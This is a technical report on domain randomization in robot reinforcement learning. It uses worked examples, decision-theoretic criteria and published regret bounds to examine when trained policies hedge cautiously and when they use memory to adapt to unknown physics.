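# Domain randomization: do the trained policies hedge or adapt?

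## What domain randomization is and what a policy can learn from it

Domain randomization is a way of training robot controllers in a simulator. For each practice run, the training program randomly changes some of the simulator's physics or appearance, such as the friction of the floor, the weight of an object, the delay before a motor responds, or the lighting. A controller trained on thousands of these variants will often work on a real robot it has never run on. It may do this by moving in one cautious way that works well enough in every variant, or by inferring during each run which variant it is in and adjusting its behaviour.

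### Why robots train in simulation

Most of these controllers come from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) says this usually needs hundreds of thousands or millions of samples, which could mean thousands of hours on a robot. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) used about 100 million samples to teach a simulated arm to push a puck across a table. At 0.04 seconds each, that is more than six weeks of continuous pushing, but a cluster of 100 processor cores finished in about eight hours. Simulators now run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors, according to *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025). Errors also do less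 harm in simulation. *CAD2RL* (Sadeghi and Levine, 2016) points out that a drone must have some collisions to learn by trial and error how to avoid them.

Every simulator is an approximation, and Aljalbout and colleagues list dozens of ways in which simulators depart from hardware. Most treat bodies as rigid and reduce contact to a few points with a simple friction law, whereas real materials deform and their friction changes with speed. Simulated motors usually deliver the commanded torque at once, but real motors lag and their gears have play. Hardly any simulator models the drop in battery voltage under load, which weakens the motors. Reinforcement learning makes such errors worse because it finds whatever earns reward. A policy can score very well in simulation with a trick that exploits a mistake in the physics and doesn't work on the robot.

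The same survey distinguishes the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, which is the difference in a policy's return between the two. The performance gap is poorly suited to the question here because a walking robot that shuffles at a crawl in both environments has a gap near zero but is still a poor walker. This report therefore uses "sim-to-real gap" to mean the return a policy loses in the real environment compared with the best policy for that environment, and by this definition the shuffling robot has a large gap.

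*How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026) compares two broad remedies available to engineers. System identification tunes one simulator to match measurements from the real robot. Domain randomization instead trains the policy across many simulators. Tobin and colleagues call the tuning slow and error-prone, and add that it cannot reproduce effects the simulator doesn't model, such as wear. Randomization does not add these effects either, but the hope is that a policy that can handle enough simulated variety will also handle them, so that the real world looks like "just another variation".

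The method took shape within about a year. In 2016, Sadeghi and Levine trained a drone to avoid collisions in simulated corridors with random textures, lighting and furniture. In 2017, Tobin and colleagues used random rendering to train a model to pinpoint objects on a table. Later that year, Peng and colleagues randomized the physics of a robot arm, which they called dynamics randomization. A few groups had varied physics earlier; Peng and colleagues credit Mordatch and collaborators with planning motions over an ensemble of physical models.

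### The averaged objective

A policy is the rule, in this field nearly always a neural network, that turns what the robot observes into an action. Training is divided into episodes, which are attempts of limited length. In the puck task, an episode is 100 actions, or roughly four seconds. Each action receives a reward, and the return is the sum of an episode's rewards, though many methods give later rewards less weight. Peng and colleagues gave a reward of 0 whenever the puck was on target and −1 otherwise, so the return was minus the number of steps the puck spent off target.

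Environment parameters are the quantities that the training program randomizes. The puck task had 95 of them. The mass of each link in the arm ran from a quarter of its normal value to four times that value, the puck's friction from 0.1 to 5, and the height of the table from 73 to 77 centimetres. Each such interval is a randomization range. Write $\mu$ for one complete set of values and $\rho$ for the distribution that produces it. Training then looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

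$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim\rho}\big[R(\pi,\mu)\big],\qquad R(\pi,\mu)=\mathbb{E}\big[r_1+r_2+\dots+r_T \,\big|\, \pi,\mu\big].$$

Here $R(\pi,\mu)$ is the policy's expected return in one environment, with $\mu$ fixed. It is the sum of the rewards $r_1$ to $r_T$ over a run of $T$ steps, averaged over many runs because noise makes runs differ even in the same environment. $J(\pi)$ then averages $R(\pi,\mu)$ over environments. Suppose half the floors in a simulator are icy. A policy that earns 10 on dry floors and 0 on ice scores 5, so it loses to a policy that earns 7 on both, even though the winner does worse on dry floors. The formula has no separate term for the real robot or for the worst case. Robust reinforcement learning, which *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (2021) describes alongside this setting, instead maximizes the return in the worst environment.

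What a policy can learn depends a good deal on how often each parameter is redrawn. Peng and colleagues drew most parameters at the start of each episode and held them fixed until it ended, but they changed sensor noise and the interval between actions at every step. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives a general rule, which is to redraw each quantity on the timescale on which it really varies. An object's mass stays the same throughout an episode, while sensor noise is new at every reading. Evidence about a fixed parameter accumulates over the episode, but when noise is drawn afresh at each step, its past values don't help predict the next one.

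The parameters $\mu$ are also hidden from the policy during training, because a real robot would not know the exact friction under its feet. (Peng and colleagues did give $\mu$ to a second network that scored the policy's actions, but that network was needed only for training.) *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and Kumar, 2021) shows that uncertainty about which environment the policy is in turns even a fully observed problem into a partially observed one. The robot may read every joint angle perfectly and still not know the friction, which affects the best action.

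A policy with memory can gather information about the physics over time, while a memoryless policy acts on the current observation alone. In the design of Peng and colleagues, the action depends on the current state and on $z_t$, a running summary of past states and actions. They suggested that the network might use this summary to infer the physics without being told which parameters to look for, a process known as implicit system identification. According to *Physical AI*, however, randomization does not by itself require an estimate of the current dynamics, although a policy that sees its own history may learn to adapt.

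### Four responses to a variation

Papers describe the trained policies differently. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* describes behaviour that stays robust on the real system, while Peng and colleagues describe policies "capable of adapting to very different dynamics". Both "robust" and "adaptive" are too coarse. Suppose someone is crossing a car park that may be icy.

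Some variations don't affect the task, so a policy should ignore them. The colour of parked cars, for example, has no bearing on where to step. Sadeghi and Levine wanted their drone to ignore wallpaper because it doesn't change where a wall is, and a network trained on many kinds of wallpaper comes to rely on geometry. Ignoring such variations doesn't hurt performance and needs no memory. Whether a variation can safely be ignored depends on what the simulator ties it to. If the simulator draws the ground's colour and friction independently, colour carries no information about grip in simulation, even though a dark sheen on real tarmac does.

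Friction does matter, and one response is to hedge by taking short, wide steps the whole way across, whether or not there is ice. People do this readily. In *Anticipatory control of human gait following simulated slip exposure*, Swart, den Otter and Lamoth (2020) had 30 young adults walk on a treadmill and then warned them that it might slip. Their steps immediately became wider and shorter, before any slip had occurred.

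Nothing happened for the next 205 strides, and the cautious gait faded. The walkers adapted to evidence they got just by walking, since each uneventful stride was a small piece of evidence that the belt was running normally. Someone in the car park whose shoes keep gripping will lengthen their stride in the same way.

How much evidence arrives depends on how one moves, and a hedger may get very little. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, work through about the smallest example possible. An object at position $x$ receives a push $u$ and moves to $ax+bu$ plus some noise; the aim is to bring it to zero. The strength $b$ of the push is unknown, with best guess $m$ and variance $v$. A controller that treats its best guess as exact will push by

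$$u=-\frac{a\,m\,x}{U+m^2},$$

where $U$ is the price of effort. A controller that minimizes the expected cost of the next step adds the uncertainty to the denominator:

$$u=-\frac{a\,m\,x}{U+m^2+v}.$$

The cautious controller therefore pushes more gently the more uncertain its estimate is. A push of strength $u$ reduces the variance of the estimate from $v$ to $vQ/(u^2v+Q)$, where $Q$ is the variance of the noise. With $a = m = x = Q = 1$, $U = 0$ and $v = 9$, the confident controller pushes with a strength of 1 and cuts its variance from 9 to 0.9. The cautious one pushes with a strength of 0.1 and still has a variance of about 8.3. In the extreme case, caution stops the controller from acting and therefore from learning, which control engineers call the turn-off phenomenon.

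The cautious push is optimal when only one step is left, because the controller has no later step in which to use what it learns from the push. With more steps left, a controller can do better by also counting the value of information, and may take an exploratory action, pushing partly to learn more. The person in the car park does the same when they rub a shoe over the ground before putting their weight on it.

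Robots can learn this too, at least when they are rewarded for it. In *Learning to See Physical Properties with Active Sensing Motor Policies*, Margolis, Fu and colleagues (2023) trained a four-legged robot alongside a network that estimated ground friction from its recent sensor readings. Errors in the estimate usually train only the estimating network, not the gait. When the researchers added a reward for accurate estimates, the robot learned to drag or swipe a foot along the ground. Without that reward, a policy that received the friction estimates as an input walked better than one that did not, but the estimates made while it walked were worse. The researchers' explanation is that a well-adapted robot rarely slips, and slipping is what distinguishes one surface from another. If they are right, a poor friction estimate is only weak evidence that a policy has not adapted.

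### Estimating a speed and identifying a friction

A policy can also use memory for state estimation, which is easy to mistake for adaptation. A legged robot has sensors for its joint angles and an inertial unit for its rotation and acceleration, but neither directly measures how fast the body is travelling over the ground. *Physical AI* explains that a controller can recover this speed while a foot is planted, because the motion of the leg's joints then gives the motion of the body above it. The speed changes from one second to the next, whereas friction is a lasting property of the environment that a policy would have to identify from how the body has responded to its commands.

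Estimating the state and identifying the environment's parameters are mathematically similar. Klenske and Hennig put the unknown state and the unknown parameters into one long vector and apply the same inference to both; in their basic model, the parameters are just the entries that stay constant. A network with memory may well handle both as a single task, but anyone interpreting the network needs to distinguish them. A policy could use its memory to estimate the robot's speed and still hedge by taking the same short steps on every floor. It might comfortably outperform a memoryless policy, but that would not be evidence that it had detected ice. One rough control is to train both kinds of policy in a simulator where nothing varies between episodes. Any advantage that memory brings there cannot come from identifying the environment.

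### Telling hedging from adaptation

Adaptation here means a change in behaviour that both depends on the policy's history and improves its return in the environment it is in. Behaving differently on ice and on dry ground is not enough to show adaptation, because a memoryless policy does this too. When the robot slides on ice, such a policy reacts to the slide in its current observation, and it reacts to the tenth slide in the same way as to the first.

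Dependence on history is not enough on its own to show adaptation. In a later phase of their experiment, Swart and colleagues put their walkers through 50 slips and then stopped the slips without telling them. The walkers kept up a cautious gait for a while, even though they had walked normally on the same belt at the same speed before the warning. Their steps still depended on the earlier slips, which no longer reflected how the treadmill was behaving.

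State estimation is still a rival explanation, because it also depends on history and raises the return. It should help about equally whichever floor the history comes from. If the policy adapts to the floor, however, it should do better on ice with a history gathered on ice than with one gathered on dry ground, and the reverse should hold on dry ground.

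## What the training objective rewards: caution, adaptation or both

Domain randomization trains a policy to maximize its average return over the training environments. That objective has no separate term for caution or adaptation, so which of them the policy learns depends on the task. An example with two possible floor surfaces shows why, and it is simple enough to calculate every return by hand.

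### A floor that may be slippery

At the start of each episode the simulator makes the floor grippy or slippery with equal chance, and the floor stays that way for all 10 steps. The robot cannot see which floor it is on. At each step it walks either fast or slowly. Fast walking earns +1 on a grippy floor and −1 on a slippery one, while slow walking earns 0.4 on both.

A memoryless policy gets the same observation at every step, so it can only choose how often to walk fast. A fast step earns +1 half the time and −1 the other half, which averages to 0, while a slow step always earns 0.4. The best memoryless policy therefore hedges by walking slowly the whole way, which earns 4 in total.

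A policy with memory can take one fast step and remember whether the robot slid. On a grippy floor it keeps walking fast and earns 10. On a slippery floor it loses 1 on the first step and then takes nine slow steps at 0.4 each, for a total of 2.6. Its average is 6.3. An informed policy, which knows the floor from the start, earns 10 on the grippy floor and 4 on the slippery one, for an average of 7. The policy with memory averages 0.7 less because it has to test the floor, and on half the floors that first step earns −1 instead of 0.4.

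The best policy also depends on the mix of floors. If a fraction $p$ of them is grippy, trying fast walking once earns $2.6+7.4p$ on average, which beats slow walking when $p$ exceeds about 0.19. A memoryless policy should switch to fast walking only when $p$ exceeds 0.7, and it will then walk fast on every floor. With 90% grippy floors it averages 8, although it scores −10 on each slippery one. So a policy that acts the same way in every environment isn't necessarily cautious, because it does whatever earns the most on average, even though this may score very badly in a rare environment.

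The best policy also depends on the time left. With $n$ steps to go and an even mix of floors, trying fast walking earns $0.7(n-1)$ on average and slow walking earns $0.4n$. Trying fast walking is better with three or more steps left. With one or two left, the best policy walks slowly even though the floor is still unknown.

These figures describe the best policies, which a training algorithm may not find. A fast first step is worth taking only if the policy then uses the result. A policy that takes the fast step and then walks slowly regardless of the result scores 3.6, less than the 4 it would get by never trying. Trying raises the score only if the policy follows a successful first step with fast steps at least 15% of the time. Reinforcement learning can overcome this because the policy acts partly at random during training, so it takes some fast steps by accident and can learn what to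 do after one. If the randomness fades too soon, the policy may get stuck at slow walking even though it has enough memory to adapt.

### When a slip becomes a fall

Suppose instead that a fast step on a slippery floor ends the episode with a reward of −5, as a fall might. Trying fast then earns 10 on a grippy floor and −5 on a slippery one, an average of 2.5. Slow walking still earns 4, so even a policy with memory should walk slowly. Memory doesn't help here, whatever the mix of floors. A fall ends the episode before the robot can use what it learned about the floor. After a fast step without a fall, the robot should keep walking fast, which a memoryless policy that always walks fast does anyway. The informed policy still earns 7, and a larger network or longer training won't close the gap of 3.

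A longer episode could make trying worthwhile. Over $n$ steps, trying fast earns $n/2-2.5$ and slow walking earns $0.4n$, so trying earns more once the episode is longer than 25 steps. This is because the gains on grippy floors grow with episode length, while the penalty for a fall stays at 5.

A real robot often gets some evidence before it falls. Suppose that the first slow step produces a cue, perhaps a slight skid of the foot, which is right 80% of the time. If the cue points to a grippy floor, nine fast steps are worth $0.8\times 9-0.2\times 5=6.2$ on average, against 3.6 for nine slow ones. If it points to a slippery floor, the policy should keep walking slowly and earn the 3.6. The two cues are equally likely, so a policy that obeys them earns

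$$0.4+\tfrac12(6.2+3.6)=5.3.$$

The best policy starts cautiously and then adapts. Getting the cue doesn't reduce its reward, since a hedging policy would have taken the slow step anyway. If the cue were right less than about 61% of the time, however, the best policy would ignore it and stay slow.

The next case removes the cue again but lets the policy keep its memory over two 10-step trials on the same floor. The robot starts the second trial on its feet even if it fell in the first. Slow walking earns 8 over the two trials. Trying a fast pace first earns 20 on a grippy floor. On a slippery floor it earns −5 in the first trial and 4 in the second, when the robot walks slowly, for a total of −1. The average is 9.5, so trying the fast pace is again better than always walking slowly. The walking policy LocoFormer also keeps its memory from one trial to the next.

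The training objective was the same average throughout, but the best policy sometimes hedged, sometimes tested the floor immediately and sometimes moved cautiously until it had some evidence. Which behavior was best depended on whether the policy had memory, how serious a mistake was, how much information was available and how much time was left to use it. A policy with memory that hedges may therefore be doing exactly what its training rewarded. Comparing it with an informed policy won't show whether it is, because the informed policy is given information that the other could get only by taking time or risking mistakes.

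### Average, worst case and regret

Averaging over environments is itself a choice, and other criteria can rank the same policies differently. One alternative looks only at the worst environment. Another uses regret, which is the best return that any policy could get in an environment minus the return that this policy gets there. (The sim-to-real gap is the regret in the real environment.) For the floor without falls, the criteria give these scores:

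| Policy | Grippy floor | Slippery floor | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Always slow | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Fast once, then choose | 10 | 2.6 | 6.3 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Always fast | 10 | −10 | 0 | −10 | 14 |

Trying fast once has the best average and the smallest maximum regret. Slow walking has the best worst case, but choosing it means losing 6 points on grippy floors to gain 1.4 on slippery ones. A policy that chose at random at the start, trying fast with a probability of about 0.8, would reduce the maximum regret slightly further, to about 1.1 points. If a fast step on a slippery floor causes a fall, slow walking is better than trying fast on all three criteria.

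*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) connects ways of training policies to old rules for making decisions when probabilities are unknown. Drawing environments uniformly at random corresponds to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats the possibilities as equally likely. Training against an adversary that picks the worst environment corresponds to Wald's maximin rule. Savage's minimax regret rule makes the largest regret as small as possible.

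Two small examples in their paper show how the first two rules can go wrong. In the first, there are two environments. One policy earns 0 in both, and another earns 100 in one and −1 in the other. The worst-case rule selects the first policy, giving up 100 to avoid losing 1. In the second example, there are five environments and six policies. One policy earns 75 in every environment. The other five each earn 0 in a different environment and 100 in the remaining four. These five average 80, so averaging selects a policy that earns nothing in one environment. Changing the weights on the environments doesn't help, because at least one of the five will still average 80 or more. The largest regret is 25 for the steady policy and 100 for each of the others.

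Dennis and colleagues prove that minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that such a policy exists and that rewards vary less within success and within failure than the gap between the two. Domain randomization has no such guarantee. A policy trained with it can have a high average reward and still fail in part of the range, so a high average alone does not show that the policy is "robust".

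How the training environments are chosen also affects what a policy can learn. In maze experiments by Dennis and colleagues, an adversary rewarded only for lowering the policy's return had an incentive to build mazes with unreachable goals, where there is nothing to learn. Placing blocks at random seldom produced anything like a maze. Their method instead trained a second agent alongside the first and rewarded the adversary for the difference between the two agents' returns. An impossible maze then gave the adversary no reward, because both agents failed in it. Policies trained this way could solve complex test mazes that policies trained by either of the other two methods could not.

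### Making the belief part of the state

The best policy was easy to find in the floor example because a single fast step reveals which floor it is. Evidence is more often like the cue, which only makes one floor more likely than the other. A policy then needs to track how likely each environment is, and these probabilities are its belief. The standard treatment adds the belief to the state, which turns a problem with an unknown environment into one with a known but larger state. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses Duff's 2002 version, the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, in which the physical state and the belief together form a "hyperstate".

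On the floor without falls, the belief is one number $b$, the probability that the floor is grippy. Write $V_n(b)$ for the best expected return with $n$ steps to go. Then

$$V_n(b)=\max\big\{\,0.4+V_{n-1}(b),\;\; b\,n+(1-b)\,[-1+0.4(n-1)]\,\big\}.$$

The first option is a slow step, which earns 0.4 and leaves the belief unchanged. The second is a fast step. With probability $b$ the floor is grippy and the policy earns 1 on this and every remaining step; otherwise it loses 1 and walks slowly from then on. With $V_0=0$ and $b=\tfrac12$, the equation gives 0.4 for one step and 0.8 for two, and in both cases the policy should walk slowly. With three or ten steps, it should start with a fast step, and the values are 1.4 and 6.3.

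In the equation, information has value only because a better belief leads to better choices later, and the maximization weighs this benefit against the reward lost in getting the information. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) likewise describes the best policy as one that selects actions both for the reward they yield and for information it can use to get more reward later. The best policy therefore does not try to find out everything. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that optimal exploration does not try to reduce uncertainty about irrelevant matters. In the example of the floor with falls, the best policy never learns even something that matters a great deal, because finding out would lose more reward than the knowledge would gain.

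A policy that solves this problem is Bayes-optimal, and it cannot do better on average than the informed policy. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) notes that the two perform equally well when, for example, there is no uncertainty to begin with. They also perform equally well if one strategy is best in every environment.

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) applies this framework to domain randomization. In its model, the policy with the highest average return generally depends on the history of the episode. The paper uses the model to prove bounds on the sim-to-real gap, but it assumes that training finds this best policy. The example of the wasted fast step shows that training may not find it.

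A neural network can behave well without explicitly computing the belief $b$. Because $b$ is a function of past observations and actions, a network with enough memory can in principle respond to that history as if it had worked out the probabilities. Supplying a belief may still help in practice. In *Heuristic Transformer*, Dippel, Peng and Lisitsa (2026) trained one network to summarize past experience as a belief about the current task's rewards, and gave both this belief and the raw history to a transformer policy. In a grid world with a hidden goal, the policy adapted faster than a similar transformer given only the history. The experiment involved unknown rewards rather than unknown physics, but it suggests that a network given a long history won't necessarily summarize it well.

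### Caution and probing

Control engineers had met the same problem decades earlier. In 1960 Alexander Feldbaum observed that a controller of an uncertain process has two jobs, and he called this dual control. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) describes the jobs as directing the process towards its goal and probing it to control it better later. Klenske and Hennig treat dual control as an older name for Bayesian reinforcement learning.

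On the floor without falls, with a 60% chance of grip, the confident controller from the pushing example, which engineers call certainty-equivalent, assumes grip and walks fast. It learns only incidentally whether the floor grips. For the cautious controller, a fast step is worth only 0.2, so it walks slowly, learns nothing and faces the same choice at the next step. A dual controller takes the fast step too, but its decision includes the value of learning whether the floor grips. The dual and certainty-equivalent controllers act differently when the chance of grip is 40%, because the certainty-equivalent controller then assumes the floor is slippery. It walks slowly for 4 points, whereas the dual controller still tries a fast step and averages 5.56.

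Exact dual control is rarely feasible. In Klenske and Hennig's pushing example, the expected cost has no closed formula even with only two steps, so they estimated it by sampling. The cost was lowest for a push to one side or the other and higher for no push, because the controller learns the strength of a push only by making one.

Probing is hard to compute, so engineers have long wanted to know when they can leave it out. The classical answer, from Bar-Shalom and Tse in 1974, is that for a certain class of problems, certainty-equivalent control is optimal if the controller's actions don't affect how accurate its estimates will be. *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson, 2026) shows that this condition is stricter than it needs to be. In the paper's model, an unknown number multiplies each action, so larger actions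 always give better estimates. Even so, the controller can ignore this benefit at any one step if its expected future cost is the same however much it learns. For example, if a slippery floor wore out the robot's feet at the same rate however it walked, learning about the floor sooner wouldn't reduce the wear.

How much an action reveals can determine which kind of controller is needed. Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations*, studied a system in which the sensor reading is proportional to the action. They measured how much different controllers could improve on a fixed plan that ignores all observations. When the information was weak enough, no controller could beat the plan by more than a constant amount, however long the run. A certainty-equivalent controller's advantage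 grew in proportion to the length of the run when the information was strong enough, even though the controller never deliberately probed the system.

For a range of intermediate strengths, the certainty-equivalent controller gained at most a constant amount, while a controller that occasionally probed gained in proportion to the length of the run. The certainty-equivalent controller gets stuck because a small estimate leads to a small action, which yields a weak reading that barely changes the estimate. The hidden quantity in this system is a state that keeps changing, so the result applies to a fixed parameter such as friction only by analogy. Still, it suggests that robots could adapt well on some tasks without exploratory actions, but on others would gain almost nothing from memory unless they also learned to probe.

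Jia (2026), in *Sharp Critical Minimax Laws and No-Learning Thresholds in Continuous-Time Adaptive Control*, gives an exact boundary for one such problem. The ideal action depends on an unknown number between $-H$ and $H$, the episode lasts for a time $T$, and a controller that doesn't act learns nothing. Never acting achieves the smallest possible largest regret exactly when

$$H^4\,T\le \tfrac12.$$

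Greater uncertainty and longer episodes both make experimenting worthwhile, but uncertainty has a much larger effect. Doubling $H$ shifts the boundary as much as making the episode 16 times longer. Just past the boundary, the benefit of experimenting is tiny, and it grows roughly as the fourth power of the distance beyond it. If robot tasks are similar, experimenting will sometimes be optimal but improve the return too little for a noisy training algorithm to learn it.

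A worst-case objective can also produce exploration, if staying ignorant is the most dangerous option. On the floor, it led to slow walking because slow walking was safe. Someone steering a boat towards rocks, with a rudder that may be wired in reverse, has no safe option. The boat will hit the rocks if they don't steer, or if they steer confidently and are wrong about which way the rudder works. *Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) derives a worst-case controller for unstable systems of this kind, where the direction in which an action works may be unknown. While the controller has too little data, it adds a random component to its actions to learn how the system responds. Once it has enough, it stops randomizing and acts on its estimate. In one simulation, it did nothing for three steps, while exploring was not yet worthwhile, then randomized its action for a single step and quickly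 learned the system's response.

### Why a policy without memory may act at random

The best policy without memory can also be partly random for a different reason. Ghosh and colleagues show this for a policy that has trained on a limited set of environments and must then work in new ones. Many environments are consistent with the training data. They model this as an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a decision problem with a partly hidden state, and "epistemic" means that the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. Each episode draws one of the environments that fit the training data, in proportion to its probability, and keeps it fixed and hidden until the end.

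The epistemic POMDP is the same construction as domain randomization, except for where the distribution comes from. In the epistemic POMDP, the distribution represents the uncertainty that remains after seeing the training data. If the starting assumptions are right, the average return over this distribution equals the expected return in the new environment. In domain randomization, an engineer chooses the distribution $\rho$. The average return over $\rho$ equals the expected return on the real robot only if $\rho$ reflects what the engineer knows about that robot, and ranges chosen for convenience may not.

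To test the idea, Ghosh and colleagues turned image classification into a game. The policy sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses its label. Each wrong guess carries a penalty of 1, and the game continues with the same picture until the policy guesses correctly or has made 20 guesses. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained on 10,000 pictures, learned to give one fixed answer to each picture. On a new picture, it was either right at once or repeated the same mistake until the game ended. A version that guessed at random after a first mistake and one that worked by elimination both did better on new pictures, although all three did equally well on the training pictures.

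Elimination is the best strategy with memory. Without memory a policy cannot know what it has already tried, and its best option is to choose each label with a probability proportional to the square root of the chance that the label is correct. Take a robot at a door that opens with a push 80% of the time and with a pull otherwise, where each failed attempt costs 1. With memory, the robot pushes first and pulls if that fails, at an average cost of 0.2. If a memoryless robot pushes with probability $q$ on each attempt, the expected number of failures is

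$$\frac{0.8}{q}+\frac{0.2}{1-q}-1.$$

This is smallest when $q/(1-q)=\sqrt{0.8/0.2}=2$, so the robot should push two times out of three, for an average penalty of 0.8. With a limit of 20 attempts, a robot that always pushed would have an average penalty of 4, because it would fail to open a fifth of the doors. Choosing at random didn't help on the slippery floor, where each fast step replaced a reward of 0.4 with an average reward of 0. Varying the attempts helps at the door because one success stops the penalties, and a robot that keeps repeating the wrong action never succeeds.

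The best action for a memoryless policy may also be one that is suboptimal in every environment. Another example from Ghosh and colleagues has two equally likely environments and three actions. One action earns 1 in the first environment and −2 in the second, another does the reverse, and the third always earns 0. Either risky action loses 0.5 per step on average, so a policy without memory does best by always taking the safe action that earns 0. A policy with memory can try a risky action once, find out which environment it is in, and earn 1 at every later step. Training a specialist for each environment and then choosing among their actions would never produce the memoryless optimum, because neither specialist would use the safe action.

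A robot that pushes a door twice and then pulls it open may not have learned from its failures, because the memoryless robot will often do the same by chance. If a robot has learned, a failed push makes it more likely to pull on the next attempt, whereas the memoryless robot has a one in three chance of pulling every time.

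## Theorems on memory and the loss in the real world

One can work out the best policy by hand for two kinds of floor, but not for a realistic simulator. One can still prove limits on how much the best policy loses in the real world, as Chen and colleagues did in 2021. Most later theory on domain randomization builds on their model or responds to it.

### A simulator with M hidden environments

Chen and colleagues treat the simulator as a set of $M$ Markov decision processes (MDPs). Each process specifies an environment's states, its actions, a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The environments differ only in these probabilities, much as friction changes what a motor command does. At the start of each episode, the simulator picks one environment uniformly at random and keeps it for all $H$ steps. This setup is called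 a latent MDP because the policy observes the state but not which environment it is in.

The ideal policy $\pi^*$ has the highest average return over the $M$ environments of any policy, including those with memory. The real world is assumed to be one of the $M$, written $\mu^*$. The sim-to-real gap is then

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi^*)=\max_{\pi}R(\pi,\mu^*)-R(\pi^*,\mu^*).$$

The reward at each step is at most 1, so the gap cannot exceed $H$. A useful bound has to grow more slowly than $H$, so that the loss per step shrinks towards zero as episodes get longer.

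### How the loss grows with the length of an episode

The first bound applies when the environments can be told apart. For any two of them, there must be some state and action after which the probabilities of the next states differ by at least $\delta$ in total. The gap is then at most a constant times

$$\frac{D\,M^3\log(MH)\,\log^2(SMH/\delta)}{\delta^4}.$$

$S$ is the number of states, and $D$ is the diameter, an upper bound on the average number of steps the quickest route takes from any state to any other. The episode length $H$ appears only inside logarithms. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, tightened the proof so that only the factor $\log(MH)$ still depends on $H$. When an episode grows from a thousand steps to a million, that factor at most doubles, whereas the total from a constant loss per step would grow a thousandfold.

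Some environments are so alike that no episode is long enough to distinguish them. Without the separation condition, the gap is at most a constant times

$$D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}.$$

With 100 environments, increasing the number of steps from a thousand to a million now multiplies the bound by about 40, so the bound on the loss per step still shrinks.

In general no policy can keep its loss much below $\sqrt H$. Chen and colleagues prove that for every policy there is some set of $M$ environments, one of them real, in which it loses at least on the order of $\sqrt{DMH}$. The idea comes from slot machines, where a robot faces $M$ levers and one pays a small amount $\varepsilon$ more than the rest. It takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ pulls of a lever to notice the difference, and in $H$ steps each lever gets about $H/M$ pulls. If $\varepsilon$ is about $\sqrt{M/H}$, the episode is nearly over by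 the time the robot finds the good lever, and the robot has lost about $\varepsilon H=\sqrt{MH}$. This is about the worst case, because the robot would find a bigger difference sooner and lose less by missing a smaller one. The upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate in $H$, apart from a logarithm, but at very different rates in $M$.

### Bounding a policy that nobody can write down

These bounds are hard to prove because nobody knows what the ideal policy does. Chen and colleagues therefore construct a simpler policy that they can analyse.

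When the environments are separated, the simpler policy identifies the true one by elimination. It picks two candidate environments and finds the state and action for which their predictions differ most. It visits that state many times, takes the action, and records the outcomes. It then discards the candidate under which those outcomes are less likely. The quickest route to the state depends on the unknown environment, so the policy tries each candidate's route in turn, for $2D$ steps each. The correct route reaches the state within those steps at least half the time. After $M-1$ eliminations one candidate is left, and the policy acts optimally in that environment until the episode ends. The length of the testing phase grows only logarithmically with $H$, and each of its steps loses at most 1.

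The rest of the proof is short. Let $C$ be the most that the simpler policy loses in any of the $M$ environments. The ideal policy has at least as high an average return, so its average loss is also at most $C$. Its losses in the $M$ environments therefore add up to at most $MC$. None of them can be negative, so even if the whole loss fell on the real environment,

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi^*)\le MC.$$

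This argument doesn't require the ideal policy to resemble the simpler one. The ideal policy may test the environment in some other way, or never identify which environment it is in.

The simpler policy for environments that are hard to tell apart doesn't need to identify which one it is in either. It acts as if it were in the candidate environment with the highest achievable reward per step, and drops that candidate only when observations differ from the candidate's predictions by more than chance would explain. If the policy keeps receiving the predicted reward, acting on the wrong candidate does no harm.

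Identifying the environment more efficiently than by comparing candidates two at a time may require more structure than separation alone. In *Test-Time Regret Minimization in Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Mutti and Tamar (2024) studied a closely related problem, in which a learner that knows all $M$ environments spends many episodes in one of them. They proved that under separation alone, the loss must grow at least in proportion to $M$, but that it can grow much more slowly if the environments have more structure. For example, if each test rules out a fixed share of the remaining candidates, the loss depends on the logarithm of $M$. It can also help if a few actions are informative in every environment, as when a robot exploring dark terrain lights a torch.

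### What a policy loses without memory

The slippery-floor example shows why memory matters for these bounds. A memoryless policy that walks fast with probability $q$ loses $0.6(1-q)$ per step on a grippy floor and $1.4q$ on a slippery one. The best compromise is $q=0.3$, which loses 0.42 per step on both floors, or $0.42H$ over an episode of $H$ steps. A policy that tests the floor once and remembers the result loses at most 1.4 in total, however long the episode.

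Chen and colleagues remark that, in the worst case, the loss of any memoryless policy grows in proportion to $H$. In other cases, a memoryless policy can do well if one strategy is nearly best in every environment, or if the current observation reveals the environment.

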